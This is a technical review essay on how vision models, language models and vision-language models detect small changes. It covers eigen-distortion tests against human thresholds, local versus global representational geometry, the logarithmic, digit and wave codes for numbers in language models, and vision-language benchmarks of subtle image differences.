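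Object recognition may be the wrong training for this purpose. Berardino and colleagues therefore fitted several other models to TID-2008, a collection of human ratings of distorted photographs, and tested them on 19 people. One was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another, VGG-IQA, reweighted the layers of VGG-16 using 13 weights. The simplest were four models of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The full version, On-Off, has 12 parameters. It compares each point with its surroundings, then divides the result by local luminance and again by local contrast, which is known as gain control. The other three models leave out parts of On-Off.

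| Model | Gain control | Correlation with new ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | none | 0.86 |
| VGG-IQA | none | 0.84 |
| On-Off | luminance and contrast | 0.82 |
| LGG (one channel) | luminance and contrast | 0.83 |
| LG (one channel) | luminance only | 0.74 |
| LN (one channel) | none | 0.66 |

The convolutional network did best on the ratings. But all three models with gain control beat it on the eigen-distortions, and they also beat VGG-IQA and every layer of VGG-16 on that test. These three included LG, even though its correlation with the ratings was much lower than the convolutional network's.

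The ratings cover a limited set of distortions, and a network with 436,908 parameters can fit them while having almost any sensitivity in directions they didn't test. Power iteration searches all directions, so it finds the untested ones where the network fails. Berardino and colleagues conclude that the biological structure constrained the small models and helped them generalise. Gain control that divides by local luminance plus a constant also makes a model's threshold grow with luminance, as in the amended form of Weber's law, ΔS = kS + c. People need larger changes in bright regions too, so part of the small models' advantage may come from discriminating by ratio.

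### Changes that separate two models

Two models can agree on the most and least noticeable changes and still disagree about everything in between. Measuring a person's thresholds in enough directions to settle the matter is hopeless. For a 100 × 100 image, Zhou, Chun and colleagues put the cost at around 10,000 hours per person. Their *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (2023) looks instead for the two changes on which a pair of models, A and B, disagree most. These generalised eigen-distortions are the changes that maximise and minimise

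εᵀF_Aε / εᵀF_Bε

A person then looks at the original and the two altered versions and picks the more noticeable change. One trial per image can be enough to favour one model.

However, a trial can distinguish two models only if the strengths of the two changes are set so that the models predict different choices. Suppose model A has thresholds of 1 and 10 in two directions, and model B has thresholds of 2 and 5. If both changes have the same length, both models predict that the first is more noticeable, so a person's choice of the first is no evidence for A over B. If the second change is five times as long as the first, A still predicts the first but B predicts the second, so the person's choice is evidence for one model over the other.

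This problem does not arise in the main neural-network experiment by Zhou, Chun and colleagues. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten digits, one with a penalty favouring sparse weights (L1) and the other with a penalty favouring smooth weights (L2). For each of 200 digits, they chose one change that had no effect on the first network's hidden layer and one that had no effect on the second's, so the two networks always made opposite predictions. The L1 network's predictions matched one participant on 78% of the digits and the other on 80%. Its reconstructions were slightly worse (an average error of 0.017, against 0.012), so choosing the network that was more accurate on the training task would have meant choosing the one that matched the participants less often. Because the experiment used only two participants and two small networks,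 it is stronger evidence for the method than for any general claim about sparse weights.

### Changes that separate many models

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, a paper they revised in 2025, extended the idea to any number of models. For two changes u and v, they compute each model's log sensitivity ratio,

log(d(u)/d(v))

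and search for the pair that makes this ratio vary most across the models. A model ten times as sensitive to u as to v has a ratio of 2.3, and one equally sensitive to both has a ratio of 0. The assumed noise level cancels out of the ratio. The method also saves a great deal of testing. With eight models, eigen-distortions require 16 changes per image and separate comparisons of every two models require 56, while principal distortions require two.

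Feather and colleagues first applied the method to the four models of early vision. They scaled the two changes until a given model was equally sensitive to both, then checked whether the results looked equally distorted. For LG and LGG, one change was obvious and the other invisible. For the full model, both were visible, which fits the earlier finding that it predicts human perception best. But both were also visible for LN, the version without gain control, which had done worse than LG and LGG on eigen-distortions. A model can therefore match human perception on one pair of changes and fail on another. The comparisons also relied on judgements by eye rather than measured thresholds.

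The researchers next compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast regions, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. The pattern held for three copies of each network trained from different random starting weights. It depended on image detail rather than objects. When the researchers blurred the foreground or the background, the change to which AlexNet was more sensitive moved to the part that stayed sharp.

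If texture causes the difference, training that discourages reliance on texture might remove it. Feather and colleagues added versions of both networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep their content but take on the texture of something else. The principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture. When adversarially trained versions replaced the ones trained on Stylized ImageNet, the distortions separated the networks by training instead. Most layers of the standard networks were relatively more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were relatively more sensitive to smooth shifts of colour and to shading around edges.

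Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training dramatically changes local sensitivity and that stylised training does not. The second conclusion is too strong, because their method finds the pair of changes on which the whole set of models differs most. If the models divide by architecture on that pair, then architecture mattered more than stylised training there, but stylised training could still have altered sensitivity in other directions.

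Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani provide better-controlled evidence on adversarial training because they kept the architecture fixed. They trained many copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, some ordinarily and others with one of three adversarial methods. They then searched for smooth image distortions that affected one group of networks more than the other, and tested these distortions on new images and new networks. The separation between ordinary and adversarially trained networks was 0.99 to 1.22 on their scale, compared with 0.28 between two of the adversarial methods. Adversarial training therefore affects sensitivity to smooth distortions as well as to pixel noise.

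### Local and global geometry

Researchers more often compare networks by their global geometry, the pattern of distances between the representations of many different inputs. The Fisher matrix describes local geometry, the way the representation moves around a single input. Two codes can have nearly the same global geometry but very different local geometry. Suppose one code stores a value s between 0 and 1 as s itself, and another stores it as s + 0.01 sin(500s). The stored values never differ by more than 0.01 and correlate at above 0.999, so the codes would look almost identical in a comparison of widely spaced inputs. But the slope of the first code is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −4 and 6. With the same small noise, the second code is up to six times as sensitive as the first at some points and has no local sensitivity at others.

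Conversely, *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) describes how bending a line of responses into different shapes changes the distances between far-apart points but does not change the Fisher information anywhere on the line, which depends only on how fast the response moves along it. Zhou, Chun and colleagues used two simulated neurons to construct examples of both kinds. Several standard similarity measures rated two codes with different thresholds as a near-perfect match, and two codes with identical thresholds as very different.

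The local geometry of an encoder's representations may predict some abilities better than their global geometry does. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested 26 image encoders on matching pictures by which shape was in which position, ignoring colour. Two measures of how evenly an encoder spreads its representations of ImageNet photographs barely correlated with accuracy (r = 0.10 and 0.11). The effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representation responds to small changes, correlated with accuracy much more strongly (r = 0.69).

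Much of that correlation comes from three versions of ResNet-50, which have the three highest accuracies and the three highest effective ranks. Among the other 23 encoders, the correlation in Chung and Kim's published scores is about 0.46. That is still higher than the correlation for any of the global measures on the full set, but it leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

### Assumed noise and very small changes

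Ratios still depend on how the assumed noise varies across activations, though not on its overall level. In the two-pixel example, if the noise on the first activation is 100 instead of 1, an opposite change must be 5 per pixel to reach the threshold, the same as a joint change, so the hundredfold difference disappears.

Nothing in a deterministic network determines the right noise pattern. Dividing the first activation by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights on it by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But with equal noise on every activation, sensitivity at that layer differs a hundredfold between directions in the original network and not at all in the rescaled one. Thresholds computed at an inner layer therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. This is less of a problem at the final output, because its scale affects what the network does.

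The pattern of the noise matters in cases where scientists can measure or test it. Zhou, Chun and colleagues compared two models of human colour vision that had the same average responses in the eye's colour receptors but different noise. One model predicted thresholds in the wrong orientation for greens and yellows, and the other did so for purples and reds. A mixture of the two kinds of noise fitted people's thresholds better than either alone. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used recordings from mice to identify which visual area a group of neurons came from. They were right 22% of the time using JᵀJ alone and 46% when they included the measured noise, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

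A second assumption is that the change is small enough for the slope at the original image to remain accurate. For the rippled code above, the slope at s = 0 is 6. With noise of 0.01, the slope predicts a threshold of 0.0017, which is nearly right. With noise of 0.1, it predicts 0.017, but the true threshold is about 0.09, because the ripple rises and falls several times over that distance. So although the noise level cancels out of a ratio of slopes, it still determines whether those slopes can be used to predict thresholds. The approximation is also most doubtful for the least noticeable kinds of change, since these have to be large before anyone can see them.

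### Human judgements and newer networks

Direction matters in newer networks too. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, calculated how strongly the output of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, responds to small changes in the features of its first block. Of 384 feature directions, 64 accounted for 76.5% of the output's sensitivity, and the researchers built a measure of image difference mainly from those 64. By this measure, a change in colour to one photograph had to be 2.33 times as large as a blur to count as equally different. The local approximation predicted a ratio of 2.07, so it was fairly accurate at this scale. Part of the tolerance for colour changes may come from a filter the researchers added, which blurs colour before the network receives the image.

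The measure agrees well with people's ratings. JPEG compression and colour noise altered the same photograph by almost the same amount per pixel, but people rated the compressed version worse, at 1.66 out of 9 compared with 4.47 for the noisy one. By the measure, the compressed version was four times as different from the original as the noisy one was. Across four collections of ratings, the measure's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.926. The average was 0.772 when all 384 feature directions were used equally, without the colour filter or the other additions.

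This is good evidence that DINOv2 and people are sensitive to overlapping directions, at least for common distortions. It is weaker evidence about the most and least noticeable changes. Berardino and colleagues' convolutional network also correlated well with people's ratings, at 0.86, but its predictions of which changes would be most and least noticeable failed when tested on people.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, measured human thresholds along directions taken from a network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They summarised the activations of an early, a middle and a late layer for 1,000 photographs, and extracted the main components along which these summaries vary, rather than using the Fisher matrix. They then altered photographs along one component at a time. Eight people saw an original and an altered image, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The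 alteration grew or shrank according to their answers, and the threshold was the size at which they were right 70.7% of the time.

For images 4° from the centre of gaze, the average threshold was 50.7 for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle layer and 0.17 for the late layer, measured relative to how much each component varies across photographs. These units are not strictly comparable between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also measured how much the images themselves had changed at the threshold. Changes based on the early layer were again the largest. They infer that the early layer matches human vision worst, whereas Berardino and colleagues found that early layers of VGG-16 matched it best.

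The two experiments' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. In both, changes that a deeper layer responds to were easier for people to see. Berardino and colleagues ranked the deeper layers lower because people could also see changes those layers ignored, and Kamao and colleagues did not test changes of that kind. The experiments also used different networks, training and viewing conditions. A layer can respond strongly to some changes that people see and still miss many others, so measuring thresholds only along its sensitive directions cannot show how well it matches human vision.

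## Whether language models store and use numbers on a ratio scale

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers described language models' representations of numbers as logarithmic, linear, circular, wave-like and partly dependent on spelling. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because each method picks out a different part of the same activations. They do imply different detection thresholds. A logarithmic scale with fixed noise produces Weber's law, while a code built from digits or waves can separate 500 from 501 about as easily as 5 from 6.

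### Five descriptions of the same activations

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models small numbers and numbers close to successive powers of ten. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which activations vary most, then measured the factor by which the gap between successive groups of numbers grew with each power of ten. A factor of 1 indicates a logarithmic scale, and a factor of 10 indicates a linear one. The factor was 0.83 for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.05 for Mistral-7B, so both were close to logarithmic.

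A second method, partial least squares, gave factors of 2.62 and 14.87 for the same two models. It finds a direction that tracks a target, here the number itself, so it favours directions that look linear. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore trust the first method more, but in five of the six models, the direction the first method found explained less than half of the variation in the activations. Some of the logarithmic spacing could come from the length of the numerals, since each power of ten adds one digit. In some models, random letter sequences of matching lengths also fell roughly into order of length, although a single direction explained less of their variation.

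Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes, which are regressions that estimate a quantity from activations, on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes estimated the logarithm of each number, so a good fit means that the logarithm rises steadily along some direction in the activations. This is compatible with what AlQuabeh and colleagues found, although the paper's title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, suggests the opposite. Cacioli presents the two papers as contradictory and describes the probes as favouring linear targets over logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues used only logarithmic targets. The probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of them.

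Models can add and copy numbers far more precisely than that, so their activations must represent numbers more exactly. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) looked for each digit separately. Their probes place the ten possible values of a digit evenly around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. They recovered every digit of about 91% of new numbers from the activations of Llama 3 8B, and about 92% from those of Mistral 7B. When they instead placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions, they recovered fewer than 1% of the numbers.

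Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied embeddings in models with a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. Embeddings are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Probes built from waves of many different periods identified nearly every number and did better than linear or logarithmic probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which lacks the wave pattern but is still good at arithmetic. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the result to later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences, where accuracy was above 90% in most cases.

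A pure wave code does not obey Weber's law. A wave with amplitude a and period T places the number n at

(a cos(2πn/T), a sin(2πn/T))

As n increases, this point moves around a circle at a constant speed of 2πa/T. For several waves with fixed noise σ, the square root of the Fisher information is

√F = (2π/σ) √(Σ a²/T²)

where the sum runs over the waves. Since n does not appear in it, the threshold is the same at 10 as at 1,000. Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit is the special case of a wave with period 10.

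The fifth description comes from Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999, then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the number of single-character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200. The other was

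1 − e^(−|ln x − ln y|)

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.02 for 500 and 510 but 0.5 for 10 and 20. Together the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average. The ratio measure alone explained 61% and the edit distance 21%. Replacing the ratio measure with the plain difference reduced the combined figure to 57%.

These ratings are good evidence that models' similarity judgments depend partly on ratios, but they don't measure how small a difference a model can detect. A person might rate 500 and 510 as more alike than 10 and 20 and still have no doubt about which number in each pair is larger.

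Several of these descriptions can be true at once. For example, suppose a model represents a number n by its natural logarithm and represents the units digit of n as a point on a circle of radius 0.5, with noise of 0.1 on each activation.

| Pair | Distance on the logarithmic scale | Distance on the circle | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 3.6 |
| 500 and 501 | 0.002 | 0.309 | 3.1 |
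| 500 and 510 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 0.693 | 0 | 6.9 |

Suppose a model stores each number on both a logarithmic scale and a circle that represents its last digit. An experimenter who compared only widely spaced round numbers would find the logarithmic scale, and one who probed for the last digit would find the circle. The combined code violates Weber's law because its sensitivity to a difference of 1 barely depends on magnitude. It also separates 500 from 501 far better than from 510, because 500 and 510 have the same last digit. A second circle for the tens digit would fix this. If the readout used only the logarithmic part, however, the model's answers would follow Weber's law.

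### Logarithmic distances at every layer

Cacioli made the most thorough case for a logarithmic scale. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, each presented in several short carrier sentences. Cacioli averaged each stimulus's activations over its sentences, measured the distance between every pair of averages, and tested whether these distances followed the difference between the magnitudes, the difference between their logarithms, or a power law.

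The logarithmic rule fitted better than the linear one at all 16 of the later layers tested, in both models, for all three kinds of magnitude and under two measures of distance. For numbers in Llama, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation at the best layers, against 14% to 32% for the linear rule. It also fitted better at all 14 layers tested in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though the fit was looser. The same was true of the version of Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the spacing comes from learning to predict text.

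This is strong evidence about coarse spacing in models of this size, but we can learn little from it about digits or waves. Apart from 15, every number above 9 in the list ends in zero, so the list can hardly reveal a circle for the units digit. Cacioli did check the number of digits, which accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the number. But this check does not cover which digits a number has. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the other rules fitted very badly, which they did not.

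Distances between neighbouring numbers matter more for thresholds than the distance between 1 and 1,000. Cacioli defined precision as the inverse of the distance between neighbours in the list, and predicted that it would fall as numbers grew. It fell in Llama but not reliably in Mistral or Qwen. The prediction is backwards, because neighbours are easier to tell apart when the distance between them is larger and its inverse is smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the inverse distance between consecutive integers rises with magnitude. The steps in the list also grow from 1 to 5 at 10, so even on a perfect logarithmic scale the inverse distance would rise from 1.4 at 1 to 9.5 at 9, then fall to 2.5 at 10. The mixed results are therefore not evidence for or against a logarithmic scale.

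### Thresholds predicted from the frequency of numbers

Efficient coding could explain the spacing, because small numbers are more common in text than large ones. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) had already suggested this explanation for ALBERT, a smaller language model whose number embeddings are closer to logarithmic than linear. Cacioli counted about 6 million integers between 1 and 1,000 in web documents and found that their frequency falls as n^(−0.773). Weber's law requires an exponent of exactly −1. Cacioli argues that any exponent between −0.5 and −1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression, but the predictions differ greatly across this range.

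If a code maximises information and the noise is fixed, the threshold is proportional to the inverse of the frequency, which here is n^0.773. From 10 to 1,000, the threshold should therefore grow by a factor of

100^0.773 ≈ 35

instead of the 100 that Weber's law requires. A Weber fraction of 0.20 at 10 would fall to 0.07 at 1,000. The slope of the internal scale is proportional to the frequency, so adding up the slopes gives a scale proportional to n^0.227, a power law with an exponent near 0.23. The table shows how much the prediction depends on the exponent. Its last column gives the distance from 100 to 1,000 on the internal scale, divided by the distance from 1 to 10.

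| Frequency of n | Growth of threshold from 10 to 1,000 | Ratio of distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| proportional to 1/n^0.5 | 10-fold | 10 |
| proportional to 1/n^0.773 | 35-fold | 2.8 |
| proportional to 1/n | 100-fold | 1 |
| proportional to 1/n^1.5 | 1,000-fold | 0.1 |

Cacioli's fitted exponent for the models' internal scale was about 0.01, whereas this simple version of efficient coding predicts 0.23 from the measured frequencies. With an exponent of 0.01, the distance from 100 to 1,000 is only 5% greater than the distance from 1 to 10, but with 0.23 it would be nearly three times as great. The models' distances are therefore more compressed than predicted. Assuming instead that the code minimises the average squared threshold would make the mismatch worse, because thresholds would then grow only 2.4-fold and the predicted exponent would be 0.81.

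The calculation assumes that the web documents are representative of the models' training data and that distances between activations measure distances along the internal scale. It also smooths over local peaks such as the extra popularity of round numbers, which make up most of Cacioli's list. If the scale follows a curve, the straight-line distance between two far-apart numbers is shorter than the path between them, so the code looks more compressed than it is. The fitting procedure may also have affected the result. Cacioli reports an exponent of about 0.01 for all three models, which would be expected if the procedure could not return a lower value. In that case, the true compression could be even stronger than logarithmic.

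Thresholds also depend on how noise varies with magnitude. Cacioli (2026) used the spread of each number's activations across five sentences as a stand-in for noise in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*. The spread shrank slightly as numbers got larger, whereas variability in animals typically grows in proportion to magnitude. Along the main direction of magnitude in Llama, the spread for a number n was proportional to n^(−0.19). Cacioli concludes that the models space numbers as biological systems do but don't share their pattern of noise.

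On a logarithmic scale, though, noise that grows with n would violate Weber's law. The slope of such a scale is 1/n, so noise proportional to n would make the threshold proportional to n², a 10,000-fold increase between 10 and 1,000. With the measured spread, the threshold is proportional to n^0.81 and grows 42-fold, which happens to be close to the 35-fold prediction. This agreement depends on how the spread is calculated. When Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence, the overall spread was almost constant, which implies growth close to 100-fold. The spread may also not be noise, since it could be useful for a model to represent the same number differently in different sentences.

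### Comparing numbers in different formats

A logarithmic scale affects behaviour only if the model uses it to answer. In Cacioli's main behavioural task, the models had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In the 1,500 pairs, the larger quantity was 1.05 to 3 times the smaller. Llama's Weber fraction, corrected for its preference for one answer position, was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36).

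The figure for Llama is hard to reconcile with its raw accuracy. It already answered 75.2% of pairs correctly when the quantities differed by 5%, so by the usual 75% standard its threshold is about 5%, not 20%. An observer with a logarithmic scale, fixed noise and a Weber fraction of 0.20 would have an accuracy of

P(correct) = Φ(0.674 × ln r / ln 1.2)

where r is the ratio between the two quantities and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. This is 57% at a ratio of 1.05 and over 99.9% at a ratio of 3. Llama scored only 89.2% at a ratio of 3.

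Llama was therefore better than this observer at the hardest comparisons and worse at the easiest ones. Limited resolution cannot explain why it got more than a tenth of the threefold differences wrong. It may have misread some expressions or answered by position. A model that converted half of the pairs exactly and guessed on the rest would score 75% at every ratio. Llama's accuracy instead rose with the ratio, and the ratio predicted its answers better than the plain difference did, so the ratio effect is real, although a single Weber fraction describes Llama's accuracy poorly.

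For Mistral, the difference between the numbers predicted the answers better than their ratio did, so its Weber fraction of 0.53, which assumes that answers depend on the ratio, describes them poorly. Qwen showed a slightly stronger ratio effect than Llama, with 83.9% correct and a Weber fraction of 0.18, but the fraction's confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53. The Qwen and Llama estimates lie within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites, though that range is more relevant to estimating quantities than to reading numerals. People who read "47" and "48" easily pick the larger number, and closeness mainly makes them slower, as Moyer and Landauer found in 1967.

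Mistral scored at chance on the control task with plain numerals, which Cacioli attributes to a failure of instruction tuning to produce a working readout for comparisons. But a single badly handled prompt could explain the score, because the format of the question had a large effect throughout the study. Mistral scored 86.3% when a short context mentioned the two quantities. In an early version of the main task without the labels A and B, accuracy was 50% because answers followed the position of the options.

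Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numerals below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If Llama had judged these pairs by ratio, those that differed in the units should have been by far the hardest. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would distinguish 500 from 505 only 51% of the time. Llama therefore does not seem to rely on a coarse ratio scale for ordinary numerals.

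Language models are much worse at comparing numbers when the notations differ. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Models compared numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 50% to 70% when the notations differed. Linear classifiers trained on the same models' activations picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. This is clearer evidence than Cacioli's of a gap between what models represent and how they answer, because the models and the classifiers were scored on the same kind of comparison.

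Yuchi and colleagues' results also suggest that the activations contain more than a noisy logarithmic scale. When they estimated the logarithm of each number separately and compared the estimates, they did no better than chance on numbers within about 15% of each other, which is the kind of limit a ratio code would impose. In four of the seven models, classifiers trained directly on the comparison did much better on these close pairs.

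A trained classifier can show that information is available in a model, but not that the model uses it. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's objective to the training raised it to 95%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the models answered the question. Mistral, for example, almost always chose the second number, whatever its value.

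### Durations, distances and years

Cacioli treats the models' chance performance on durations and distances as the most informative case of geometry without competence, although the pairs mixed units. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. The study plan required repeating the analysis with a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway. However, the mixed units may have caused the chance performance.

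Mixed units also weaken the evidence for logarithmic spacing. Suppose the activations encoded only the unit, with seconds, minutes, hours and days spaced evenly along a line. Thirty seconds would then be one step from five minutes and three steps from two days. Since each unit is 24 to 60 times as long as the one before, these distances would follow the logarithm of duration fairly well, even though the activations didn't encode the amounts. A test in a single unit would show whether the spacing holds and whether the models can make the comparison.

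*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year". For numbers, the difference between logarithms was the best predictor of the similarity ratings in most models. For years, the best predictor in most models was a logarithmic scale of distance from 2025.

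The two scales predict very different distances between years. On a logarithmic scale of the year number, 1925 and 1975 are slightly closer together than 1625 and 1675. On a logarithmic scale of distance from 2025, the recent pair is about five times as far apart as the older one, because 1925 is twice as far from 2025 as 1975 is. The compression therefore depends on what a number stands for, so a single fixed scale for numerals cannot explain it. Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference point in advance. They also estimated the reference point separately, from where models rated neighbouring years as least similar, and got dates from 2010 to 2024 in the five models with a clear result. These findings also rest on similarity ratings, which can be logarithmic even in a model that orders any two years perfectly.

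### Evidence from larger models

No independent group appears to have repeated Cacioli's experiments, and the largest model in them has 8 billion parameters. Similarity ratings of numbers have been tested in larger models. Li and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Marjieh and colleagues included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Logarithmic or ratio measures predicted the ratings well in most of these models, so this part of the result is not limited to small models.

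The error rate depends on the model. Marjieh and colleagues asked language models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. The wrong answer, 685, shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1 chose this kind of wrong answer 36.9% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 11.4% with 70 billion, while GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.41%. GPT-4o's similarity ratings depended heavily on spelling, yet it hardly ever made spelling-based errors in this task, so ratings are a poor guide to the mistakes a model will make.

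OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94% when Yuchi and colleagues had it compare numbers written in different notations. It made errors at all ratios between the two numbers, but more when the numbers were close. This could reflect a ratio scale, but errors in converting one notation to another would also cause more wrong answers when the numbers are close. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

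### Which representations the models use

Altering a model's activations and observing the output is the most direct way to find out which part of the code it uses. Cacioli moved activations along a direction that tracks the logarithm of magnitude in 200 comparisons of differently written quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as moving along random directions. At layer 23, where the distances were closest to logarithmic, the effect was 1.2 times that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that the model uses magnitude for comparison in early layers, and that the more orderly geometry of later layers serves some other purpose.

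The evidence for this contrast is weak. In Mistral, the corresponding figures were 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at a late one, a much smaller drop, although the absolute effect also shrank. The direction is uncertain because Cacioli estimated it from 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit the data perfectly. Later layers might also use magnitude in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

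The choice of layer could also explain Cacioli's result. Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in Mistral during addition problems. Changes at the number tokens affected the answer when made before about layer 14, while changes at the last token affected it when made after about layer 20. If Cacioli altered the number tokens at layer 23, the model may already have copied the relevant information elsewhere, in which case the intervention would fail whatever scale the numbers were on.

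Zhu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that Mistral handles each digit separately when it adds. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 8 with the one from the last digit of 9999. Probes can recover the value of a whole number from the activation at its last digit, so a model that used this value would have added 9999 and answered 11,233. Mistral answered 6,913, which is 5679 + 1234. Replacing the activation at the 6 gave 7,212, or 5978 + 1234, so again only the replaced digit changed. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, which may encourage this strategy, but Levy and Geva found signs of it in Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number below 1,000. They tried to change one digit of a number by 5 without changing the others. This produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a change along a linear magnitude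 direction.

The success rate is low enough that other representations could also contribute. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, pushing the activations at layers 14 to 19 towards a larger result made the model's answer larger 73% of the time, so magnitude had some influence. This test counted any larger answer as a success, whereas the test that changed a digit required an exact number.

Levy and Geva suggest that storing numbers as digits is useful because digits resist noise. A 1% error turns a stored value of 120 into about 121, which is wrong. The same relative error on a digit leaves it closest to the correct digit, so later layers can restore it. A logarithmic scale doesn't allow this correction, but it can cover a wide range when a rough estimate is enough.

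A task that allows rough estimates provides better evidence that a model uses a graded scale. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, a number that does not appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. In animals, neurons tuned to number also respond to wider ranges at higher numbers.

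A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the activations follow a twisting curve through about six dimensions rather than a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations on this curve with the average for a different count, the model's predictions of line breaks changed, so the model uses this representation. Wider ranges at larger counts suggest that the model's thresholds grow with magnitude. Under Weber's law, they would also have to grow in proportion to the count, so a threshold of 2 characters at a count of 20 would become 14 at a count of 140.

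## Why vision-language models miss small differences between images

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these vectors together with the question. A small difference between two images can be lost in the encoder, or it can be preserved but not affect the answer. Yuchi and colleagues found the second problem when models compared numbers. The models often named the wrong number as larger, although a simple classifier could identify the right one from their activations. Vision-language models miss many differences between images for a similar reason.

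### Small changes in brightness

*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of similar images. The questions cover ten types of difference, from an object's colour to the order of two video frames, and the images include photographs, X-rays, aerial views and drawings of simple shapes. People answered 95.5% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly. The best model, GPT-5-thinking, scored 77.8%, and guessing would give 43.3%.

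This gap is widest for questions about which frame came first, how the camera moved and where an object went. These questions require reasoning about how scenes change, so much of the gap has little to do with small differences. On the intensity of facial emotions, GPT-5-thinking matched people, scoring 93.1% to their 93.0%. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be different for the leading models of late 2026.

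Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring a threshold with controlled tests. They drew scenes of coloured shapes, changed one property of one shape, and had GPT-4o choose among four descriptions of the change, with 100 image pairs at each setting. GPT-4o scored near chance (25%) when the brightness changed by 5%, and above 70% only when it changed by about 25%. If the threshold is the change at which GPT-4o scores halfway between chance and perfect (62.5%), it is probably a little below a 25% change in brightness.

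The benchmark's other drawings use the OKLAB colour scale, where a grey's lightness is the cube root of its luminance. If the controlled tests used the same scale and the percentages are relative, a 5% increase in lightness is a 16% increase in luminance, and a 25% increase nearly doubles it. People reading charts can detect differences of 2% to 8% in colour and spatial properties, so GPT-4o's threshold looks much higher than a person's. But GPT-4o also had to identify which shape had changed and in what direction, and that is harder than noticing a change.

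This threshold does not apply to vision-language models in general. The main benchmark has 700 questions about shapes that changed in lightness by 5% to 10% or in size by 15% to 20%. GPT-4o scored 31.3% on the benchmark, and GPT-5-thinking scored 84.4%.

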